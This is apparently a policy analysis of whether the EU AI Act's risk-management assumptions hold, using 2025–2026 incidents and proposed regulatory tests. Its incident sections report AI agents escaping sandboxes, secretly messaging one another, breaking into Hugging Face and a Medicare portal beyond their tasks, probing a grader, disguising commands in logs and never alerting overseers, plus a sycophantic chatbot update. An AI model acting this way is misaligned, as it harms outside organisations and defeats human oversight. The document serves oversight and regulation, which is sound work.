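A general chatbot can discuss a user's chest pain without being a medical device, because its developer does not offer it for diagnosis. Device law also excludes software meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle. A chatbot that promises to help with everyday stress may therefore need no clearance, but the same chatbot would need it if the developer sold it as a treatment for depression.

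General chatbots already answer health questions on a large scale. If a chatbot is not a device, its developer has no duty under device law to run a clinical study, control changes to the model or report injuries. The rules can discourage developers from gathering good evidence, because a developer that tests its chatbot as a treatment and advertises the results takes on those duties, while a competitor avoids them with a disclaimer.

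Regulators have begun to address products near the boundary of what counts as a medical device. In February 2025, Britain's medicines regulator published guidance on when digital mental health tools count as devices. The guidance considers what a tool does as well as its purpose. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, when the agency had authorised none. In slides on generative AI, FDA staff suggest that such products may need the De Novo route and special requirements, such as a plan to monitor performance after release.

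These steps apply mainly to products with a medical purpose, and even for those a trial may not be enough. Suppose 300 patients use a therapy chatbot and none comes to serious harm. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 percent, or 10,000 people among a million users. The trial could show whether symptoms improved on average, but not how the chatbot would respond to a rare kind of crisis. Freyer and colleagues find a related gap in the EU's proposed reform of device law, which does not address broad or agentic AI systems.

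### What other fields cannot copy

The mammography trial relied on systems that medicine had built long before AI. Sweden already invited women to regular screening, and doctors recorded the cancers they found later. By contrast, few employers have enough comparable vacancies to randomly assign them to recruiters with and without a ranking tool, and none routinely follows the careers of people it rejected. Similarly, a bank sees defaults only among the applicants it accepted.

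Radiologists are also unusual overseers because they train for years in the task the program performs and could do it without the program. A recruiter who oversees a ranking tool may know the job market well but have had only a short course on the tool, and may be under pressure to fill the post.

Outside medicine, the hardest thing to reproduce is an outcome that experts agree on. A pathologist can usually confirm from a tissue sample whether a woman has breast cancer, but two managers may disagree about whether someone was a good hire. Even in medicine, AI is hard to evaluate when experts define the outcome differently, as they did with the sepsis model. Exam marking is more promising because a school can ask a second examiner to mark the same paper without seeing the program's grade.

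## Reports of incidents in 2025 and 2026

Most AI products have no second examiner, so people often learn of a fault only after it has caused harm. The best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 involve general-purpose models and agents, and at least one of the four assumptions failed in each.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. The new version flattered users, praised poor ideas, endorsed people's anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

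OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update's automated evaluations looked good before release and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery, so the testers' vague impression was its only evidence against the favourable results, and it released the update.

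OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. That preference helped cause the fault, and the trial with real users measured much the same preference. The results of a much larger trial would therefore probably have supported the update too.

The prior-assessment assumption failed here, but the foreseeability assumption largely held, because researchers had written about flattery in language models for years. Monitoring after release worked better than assessment before it. OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, so it could restore the old version for everyone in about a day.

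### Sexualised images from Grok

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as well as nudity, so its estimate covers more than the intimate images that the EU later banned. X first limited image editing to paying subscribers and then blocked such edits to pictures of real people.

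Apps that undress people in photographs had circulated since 2019, so any team listing the hazards of an image editor would have put this misuse near the top. The purpose assumption failed. The AI Act does not normally treat a general chatbot that edits pictures as a high-risk system, so the Act's duty to reduce foreseeable misuse would not cover it. The transparency tier requires only a label, which does little to help the woman pictured.

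The Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that covers online platforms. Lawmakers then used the Omnibus to add the ban that has applied since 2 December 2026 and does not depend on a system's stated purpose. Authorities will find the ban harder to enforce when the images stay private. Grok's replies were public, so victims and journalists could find them, but an app that returns an image only to the person who requested it leaves no public record.

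### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep agents off the internet and, in this test, away from one another. The company left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products to see what the models could do, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

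*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared service for installing software, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

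Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. The agents had worked out the expected answers by other means. But they believed an automated grader would also check how they had found those answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

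OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents escaped by combining unknown flaws. This supports the argument that no team can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. Similar failures had already been reported. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its model Mythos had escaped from a sandbox when told to try, and in May, OpenAI said that one of its models had got around its restrictions to post results on a public site, as Fortune (2026) reported. Also in May, METR published a report on 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, some of those agents had escaped from sandboxes.

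The oversight assumption failed more clearly. An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know the extent of this activity. Their staff closed the known holes, rebuilt the shared service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, a day after a security alert about unusual account activity.

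OpenAI already had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

Only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some refused to take part. One hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Agents also disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The disguises were small in scale, but the AI Act relies on logs to reconstruct what an agent did, and disguised commands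 could make those logs misleading.

METR's investigation also has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the investigation's scope and excluded both the earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into the company's own systems. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

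The incident is also a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaves for customers. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. It is more relevant to the prior-assessment assumption that testing protects the public by letting the provider find the danger first. In this case, the test itself harmed people who had no connection with it.

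### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent given the apparently harmless task of researching medical spending also broke into a government system. Early on 19 June 2026, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

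OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

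The damage appears to have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. But the case goes against the assumptions that a system's purpose indicates its risks and that human oversight will catch failures as they happen. "Research medical spending" is as definite a purpose as most office tasks, and nothing in it suggested a break-in. Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government noticed the breach while it was happening.

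### Similar cases and how they came to light

Other companies have reported agents that left their tests. In September 2026, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it took to be within the test's scope (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model treated real companies as part of the exercise, which is the reverse of recognising a test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes another test in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and called the impact minimal.

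The attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, took the longest to explain. It began on 12 May 2026, and RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). In September, three independent researchers linked the attack to OpenAI. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and they fetched information in much the same way as agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but said they did so for harmless tasks. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

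| Incident (2026) | Who traced it to AI agents | Time until the affected organisation knew |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, after a security alert | About 10 days |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, from a review of old runs | 84 days |
| RubyGems, May | Independent researchers | About 4 months |

RubyGems and Hugging Face both noticed that they were under attack but could not tell who was responsible, while the Australian agency noticed nothing. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the programmer Willison (2026) sees only two explanations for OpenAI's silence about RubyGems. Either the company could not find the attack in its records even after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems.

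### Which incidents a company has to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board.

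Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what counts as serious. The Act's definition, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets it out, covers incidents that lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A company could argue that the RubyGems incident meets none of these conditions. The disruption ended within days, so it was not irreversible, and a flood of junk packages may not be serious harm to property. An authority could reply that programmers worldwide depend on the site and that its staff had to shut out new users. Euractiv infers from the three cases that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. The Commission had already urged developers that month to take incident reporting seriously.

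The definition's more basic weakness is that it depends on the harm done. An agent that leaves its sandbox and damages nothing causes no serious incident under the definition, even though the escape may be the best available warning of a worse one. OpenAI's staff had a warning of this kind in May. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but future incidents may not be.

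Reporting deadlines have a similar gap. The Code of Practice gives a provider five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when the provider learns that its model was involved. If that rule had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had until about 17 August, more than three weeks before it sent its email. But the rule would not have shortened the 54 days that passed before the company found the breach in its records, and a provider that rarely searches its logs has fewer deadlines to meet.

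### Models in testing

Product safety law generally applies once a maker offers a product to others. If a boiler bursts on the maker's test bench, workplace inspectors handle it. Article 2(8) of the AI Act likewise excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

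In a statement to Tech Policy Press reported by Soares, the Commission nevertheless said that its rules for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the large initial training run until the developer retires it. The Act's text offers some support for this view, since Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The duty would achieve little for development risks if it began only at release.

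Article 55 binds providers, meaning those who place a model on the market. If OpenAI sells a model, an authority can treat the earlier training and testing as part of that model's lifecycle, but a model OpenAI never sells arguably has no provider to owe the duty. On that reading, a developer would have the fewest duties for the models it considers too dangerous to release.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face does not meet this definition because nobody planned to try the agents out on the company. The developer's intention therefore limits what the Act covers, even when an agent has ignored that intention.

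Gianmarco Gori, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have yet to agree on how the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release, because the Act is product legislation built on concepts such as "placing on the market". He compares this with EU product liability law, which lets manufacturers defend themselves by saying that they never meant to release the product. He asks whether an AI company need only say that it did not want a model to escape, or whether authorities should examine what it did to prevent the escape.

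Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, is more worried about remedies. The AI Office can restrict a model's sale in the EU, but the developer can answer that it has fixed the fault or moved on to a different model. He suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the Code of Practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has sufficient legal powers but needs support to use them.

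In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In November it asked for more. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

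*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people interviewed by Bloomberg who said that formal investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Some lawyers think the research exclusion puts these cases outside the Commission's authority, a question only a court can settle.

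California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). If the case reaches trial, much may depend on how specifically the court defines what OpenAI had to foresee. The company could hardly have predicted this particular chain of unknown flaws, but its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission six weeks earlier, which is good evidence that it could have foreseen another escape.

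### What developers of agents foresee

One way to check the foreseeability assumption is to ask the people who would have to list an agent's hazards. In *The Perils of Agency*, published in June 2026, Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for customers and had worked on reducing the agents' risks. Each developer described their product's most worrying risks, ranked five of them and explained how their team had tried to reduce one.

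| Risk of the agent | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Actions nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
| Breaking the rules set for it | 8 |

Developers foresaw some of what went wrong in 2026. One feared that the constraints on an agent "are not really constraints", and a security team had caught another developer's agent trying to delete a computer's root folder, which holds everything on the machine. But the ten risks of agents that the researchers identified in the interviews did not include unauthorised cooperation between agents, which the Hugging Face attack depended on. The attack took place after the study appeared, so the same developers might answer differently now.

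In the ranking exercise, 14 developers prioritised risks that would make the agent do its job badly, and 13 prioritised risks that would put users off. Eleven mentioned the consequences of breaking regulations, including the AI Act. The developers paid less attention to harms further from the product, such as job losses and end users' privacy. This is a problem because the Act relies on the provider's own list of hazards, and Article 9 is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including those of people who will never be customers.

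Developers also did not always act on the risks they foresaw. Twenty-two cited the engineering effort that safeguards require, and 15 said some risks were another team's responsibility or outside their role. One said that if an agent's results could not be reproduced, that was "basically the organization's responsibility". The common remedies also made agents less useful. For example, 15 developers limited their agents to fixed steps or responses, which turns them back into something close to single-purpose tools.

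These counts cover only what the developers chose to discuss in an hour, so a low number does not mean the others were unaware of a risk. The researchers also prompted discussion with a list of principles. All 35 developers worked for one large company with its own AI ethics board, and developers at a start-up may have less help.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports can show that something is possible, but they rarely show how often it happens. Companies seldom publish how many times their agents run, so the total number of uses is usually unknown, as it is with medical devices. The Hugging Face case is a partial exception, because METR states that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent joined the message board. That figure applies only to agents with few safeguards, many of which were given impossible tasks.

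Incident reports also omit failures that someone prevented. If OpenAI had run its monitoring software in July and stopped the agents in time, the Hugging Face incident would probably never have made the news. The reports therefore understate how often oversight works, and nobody can calculate its success rate from the failures alone.

The number of undisclosed cases is unknown. The RubyGems incident is known only because outsiders recognised a pattern in public files, and an agent that left fewer traces might have escaped notice. A company that searches billions of old runs and publishes the results will also look worse than a competitor that never searches. OpenAI may be prominent in these reports because of its agents' behaviour, its disclosures, the attention it attracts or some mixture of them.

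The reports are least informative about ordinary high-risk systems. A hiring tool that ranks women slightly too low sets off no security alert, and a rejected applicant cannot detect the bias from a single rejection letter. Having few reports of such cases is therefore weak evidence that hiring tools treat people fairly.

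## How regulators can test the assumptions

Rejected applicants rarely have anything to report, so an authority that wants to know whether hiring tools are fair has to investigate for itself. It can supervise a trial, observe a system in use at a real business, or demand access to a model and test it. European and British regulators already do the first two, and the AI Office gained the power to do the third in August 2026. They have published few measurements so far.

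### Sandboxes and real-world tests

In law, a sandbox is a supervised programme in which a firm develops and tests a system with an authority's advice before selling it. Under the AI Act, the firm and the authority agree a plan, and at the end the authority writes a report that the firm can use in its conformity assessment. A firm that follows the plan in good faith does not risk a fine under the Act if something goes wrong.

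Every member state has to set up at least one sandbox. The law firm CMS gives the original deadline as 2 August 2026. According to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*, the Omnibus postponed it by a year. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that in August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running and 16 countries had not announced any plans.

Spain's sandbox gave training and advice to the providers of twelve high-risk systems, according to AESIA (2025), the country's AI regulator. Eleven of the twelve finished in June 2026. In *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation describes three phases: training on the law, adapting the systems, and verifying that they complied. The main product was a set of guides for other firms. The project is evidence that volunteers can meet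 the high-risk requirements with expert help. Because the ministry announced no error rates, it is much weaker evidence that meeting those requirements makes a system safe.

A general assistant may never enter a sandbox. FARI (2025), a Brussels AI institute, notes that sandboxes are open to any eligible provider, but their aim of helping with compliance suggests a focus on regulated systems. A vendor that has kept its assistant out of the high-risk tier by excluding hiring from its permitted uses has little reason to apply.

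The Act also lets providers of high-risk systems test them in real conditions, outside a sandbox, for up to six months with one extension. An authority must approve the plan, participants must generally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Omnibus provisions that extend this kind of testing have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. A trial can show whether the system is as accurate in use as it was in the laboratory and whether recruiters notice its mistakes. But it can't test the purpose assumption, because the provider has to run the trial for the intended purpose and so can't observe how customers use the system once nobody restricts them.

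### The AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* covers four case studies from the pilot, including one on false statements by a language model and one on whether explainable software performs worse. A third covers FAMOS, which MHRA (2025) describes as a service that monitors other companies' AI devices in use and flags changes in their performance as they happen. Hospitals and manufacturers file reports one case at a time, and those reports don't include observed failure rates. A service like FAMOS could supply them.

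The Airlock's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products from 51 applicants, according to MHRA (2026). One of its three subjects was how to manage a product's intended purpose over its lifetime. If an update causes a program that summarises consultations to start suggesting diagnoses, somebody has to decide whether it is still the same product. The NHS lists what counts as a "significant change" among the questions the Airlock is examining.

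According to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning, a national commission on medical AI reported in June 2026 that the current framework suits adaptive systems poorly because it was meant for more static devices. The commission drew partly on the Airlock. Its finding is plausible, but it rests on stakeholders' testimony rather than measurement, and companies that want to update their products freely have an interest in saying the framework fits poorly. The MHRA opened applications for a third phase of the Airlock in autumn 2026.

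### Live testing in finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, works with firms whose AI is further along in development. It planned two groups of about five to ten firms, the first starting in October 2025, according to FCA (2025). The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second began testing in April 2026 on uses that include credit score insights, money-laundering detection and payments made by AI agents, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*.

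Payments are a good area for testing prior assessment, because a wrong payment leaves a record and has a measurable cost. The FCA could compare what a bank expected with what its customers experienced. The evaluation report it has promised for the first quarter of 2027 will make it clearer whether it has done so (FCA, 2026). Even a good result would come from firms that volunteered and knew the regulator was watching.

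### What the AI Office can demand

Government AI institutes have more experience testing models than any regulator. The UK's AISI, for instance, produced the evidence that hacking scores depend on the token budget. But it relies on developers agreeing to give it access. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* points out that Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act for the institute to enforce.

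The AI Office has legal powers to test these assumptions but is still gaining experience in using them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request documents, obtain access to general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission decides what access it needs for an evaluation, which can include:

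- the source code and the model's weights;
- the computers that host the model;
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while it is running;
- everything the provider's own employees can reach.

The regulator can make the provider switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work. It can also appoint outside experts. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law.

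The AI Office has started with questions, sending its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, with additional ones for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's incidents covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). In November, researchers and members of the European Parliament sent the European Council an open letter, which Uuk summarises. It urged EU leaders to ensure that the rules are fully enforced, including through evaluations that follow up the Commission's questions. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, which the EU should be able to verify.

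### Four checks on one assistant

Suppose a company sells employers an assistant for drafting, summarising and scheduling. The company's documents all rule out using it for hiring, and they tell customers that staff must approve each email or change to a record. The company built the underlying model, so the AI Office supervises the assistant. If the company had bought the model, a national authority would normally be responsible, as the Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

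A regulator could test each assumption with one measurement. The AI Act doesn't require any of these measurements in this form, but companies and researchers have tried versions of three.

| Assumption | Check | Data needed | Current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare sampled use with the stated purpose | Random sessions from business accounts, with the actions taken | Researchers study use, but seldom against a legal purpose |
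| Foreseeability | Count later incidents that the risk file already listed | A dated risk file and a full incident record | Proposal |
| Prior assessment | Compare predicted with observed failure rates | Forecasts fixed before release and logs from afterwards | OpenAI has done it for its own models |
| Oversight | Plant known errors and count how many people catch | Errors with known answers and a record of each response | Experiments with AI; routine in airport screening |

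### Sampling what employers do

To test the purpose assumption, the authority draws 2,000 sessions at random, and two reviewers separately mark any that fall outside the stated purpose and could affect someone's job, money or health. Suppose they find 60, mostly from managers ranking job applicants. That is 3 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.75 points. If the assistant handles ten million sessions a month, about 300,000 would be consequential uses that the company's stated purpose excludes. If the authority had set a limit of 1 percent beforehand, this result would count against the assumption.

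Reviewers' mistakes could produce much of that figure. If they wrongly mark 2 percent of ordinary sessions, a true share of 1 percent will look like 3:

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02 \approx 0.03.$$

The authority therefore has to measure the reviewers' error rate first, using sessions whose correct label it knows. People disagree about legal categories often enough for this to matter.

A low share can also mislead. Even if employers do not use the assistant for hiring now, it may still be able to do it, and next month's customers may use it differently. A company could also pass by stating its purpose as "any office task", which covers almost every use. So the reviewers should count high-risk uses separately, whether or not the stated purpose covers them.

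### Going back to an old risk file

To test foreseeability, a regulator can have the company deposit its risk file on the day of release. A year later, reviewers check whether each recorded incident appears in that version. If 26 of 40 do, coverage is 65 percent, give or take 15 points. Serious and frequent incidents matter most, because the assumption is only that providers can list the main ways a system fails. If half of those incidents were missing from the file, the assumption would be hard to defend.

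Article 9 does not require a risk file for an AI assistant outside the high-risk tier. To test assumptions about such an assistant, the authority would have to use the company's systemic-risk reports on the model, if the company must produce any, or ask the company to write a risk file voluntarily.

A vague entry in a risk file can match almost any incident. "The assistant may take unauthorised actions" would cover both a serious incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and a minor one, such as booking the wrong meeting room. Reviewers should accept a match only if the entry names the kind of failure and who it would harm, and if it led to a specific test or safeguard.

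Coverage is also biased against careful companies. Suppose a company foresees 50 hazards and prevents 48, but the other two occur, along with eight it did not foresee. Only two of the ten incidents were in the file, so coverage is 20 percent, although the company foresaw 50 of the 58 hazards. Counting the attempts that safeguards blocked would correct some of this bias, if the company logs them.

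### Comparing forecasts with results

To test the assumption of prior assessment, the company records numerical forecasts before release. It might predict that the assistant will falsely report having sent an email in 20 of every 100,000 tasks. The first million tasks should then produce about 200 cases, and chance would rarely move the count by more than about 30. If the logs contain 330, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.65. One such miss is tolerable, since OpenAI's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If a quarter of the company's forecasts were too low by more than a factor of three, its tests would be a poor guide to how the assistant behaves in use.

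Rare failures defeat the comparison. A forecast of one case per million tasks implies one case in the first million, but even if it is exactly right, the probability of seeing three or more is

$$1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 8\%.$$

Three cases would therefore prove little. A company can also protect itself by forecasting high, so an authority should give lower scores to forecasts that are wrong in either direction.

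Many risk files contain no rates to compare. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for assessing risks to fundamental rights that an expert wrote for the Commission's research department. The method grades the risk to each right from low to very high and deliberately gives no numerical score. It is advice for research projects, not official guidance on the Act. Although there are good reasons not to put a number on dignity, a grade of "medium" is compatible with almost any number of later incidents. A provider that wants its assessment to be testable has to give at least some figures for failures that people can count.

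### Planting errors

Airport security systems add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. The same method works for the people who approve an AI assistant's actions. The authority asks 20 employers to take part, and software adds ten faulty requests at each, such as a request to send an email with a salary list attached. The software must cancel any faulty request that staff approve, so that no email goes out.

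If staff catch 120 of the 200, the rate is 60 percent. The simple margin of error is about 7 points, but colleagues share training and workload, so their results are not independent. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of errors per employer and $\rho$ the correlation within an employer. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$ the factor is 1.9, and the margin grows to about 9 points.

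Whether stopping 60 percent of harmful actions is bad depends on what the company has claimed. If its safety case assumes that staff will stop 90 percent, they are missing four times as many as assumed, which counts against the oversight assumption. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so they would have fallen much further short.

Staff who expect a test will be more alert than usual, and crude test errors are easier to catch than real ones. The authority also has to record how often staff reject sound requests, because someone who rejects every request would score 100 percent on the test.

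### A study of Article 9

Faroldi recommends that the AI Office commission an independent study of whether the risk management duties can be "meaningfully applied" to agents now on the market. The researchers would examine whether specific products each have a defined purpose, a bounded set of misuses and a closed list of possible harms, and report where product-style assessment still works.

This is a sensible proposal, and easier than discovering the answer through enforcement. It would also help test Faroldi's own argument. He holds that the failures are conceptual, which no survey of products could directly refute. But suppose several teams independently wrote risk files for the same agent. If the files agreed with one another and with later incidents, the conceptual problem would matter much less than he thinks, whereas his case would be stronger if each team listed different hazards.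 His outline does not cover oversight, but the researchers could test that too by planting errors for reviewers to catch.

The Commission has not announced such a study. According to its help desk for the Act, its views on agents are "only preliminary", and it has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including help evaluating agents. That work would examine whether agents are safe and secure, not whether Article 9 is a workable way to make them so.

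### Logs and privacy

All four checks depend on records held by several companies. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know about the failures. Companies in between often keep what they know confidential. For the office assistant, the vendor has the conversations, the email provider can see what was sent, and only the employer knows whether somebody lost out on a job because of a ranking.

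The six-month minimum for keeping logs covers only high-risk systems, and some vendors of assistants outside that category promise business customers that they will delete conversations quickly. If a fault surfaces after eight months, the records of it may already have been deleted.

The conversations also contain salaries, illnesses and complaints about colleagues. As a compromise, the vendor could classify sessions on its own computers and hand over only totals, while the authority reads a small sample under strict confidentiality to check the labels. This protects employees fairly well, but it lets the company under examination do most of the counting, so the authority has to choose the sample itself and make it large enough to reveal a biased classifier.

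### Providers who prepare for the check

A company that knows which account belongs to the AI Office could serve it a more cautious version of the model. The Commission's rule on logging makes this harder, and access to the weights makes it harder still, because evaluators can then run the model themselves. Neither measure stops the model from detecting that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software passed laboratory inspections, and researchers exposed it by testing the cars on ordinary roads. Regulators can do the equivalent for an AI system by comparing its behaviour in the evaluation with logs of real use from dates that the company did not know in advance.

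Regulators can also get information from insiders. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and may interview a company's staff during an investigation.

Repeated checks are better than a single check because an agent's behaviour can change with its tools and surroundings. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene when necessary. Monthly sampling would partly answer this criticism, but it would require staff and would still find most harms after they had occurred.

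### Who would do the work

The AI Office had just over 125 staff in late 2025 and 145 by July 2026, but only some of them supervise companies. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission told Parliament that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026).

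The Associated Press reported in July that 38 more people were joining. A Commission official told Soares that these posts were a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The two supervisory teams would have 110 people even if all 38 went to them. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
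| Specialists | 38 in the AI safety team | About 90 technical staff |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at its start |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |
| Pay | About $55,000 to $120,000 in advertised posts | Above usual civil service rates |

The figures for funding, pay and the British staff come from Transformer's autumn 2025 article. The institute has no law to enforce, so it can put nearly all its effort into research and testing, while the AI Office also promotes AI in industry and science. Both compete for technical staff with companies where such people can easily earn seven figures. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

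Outside experts could fill some of the gap. The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 members and can hire evaluators for a particular case. Before appointing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in the previous year. The rule is necessary, but the people best qualified to test advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as very thin.

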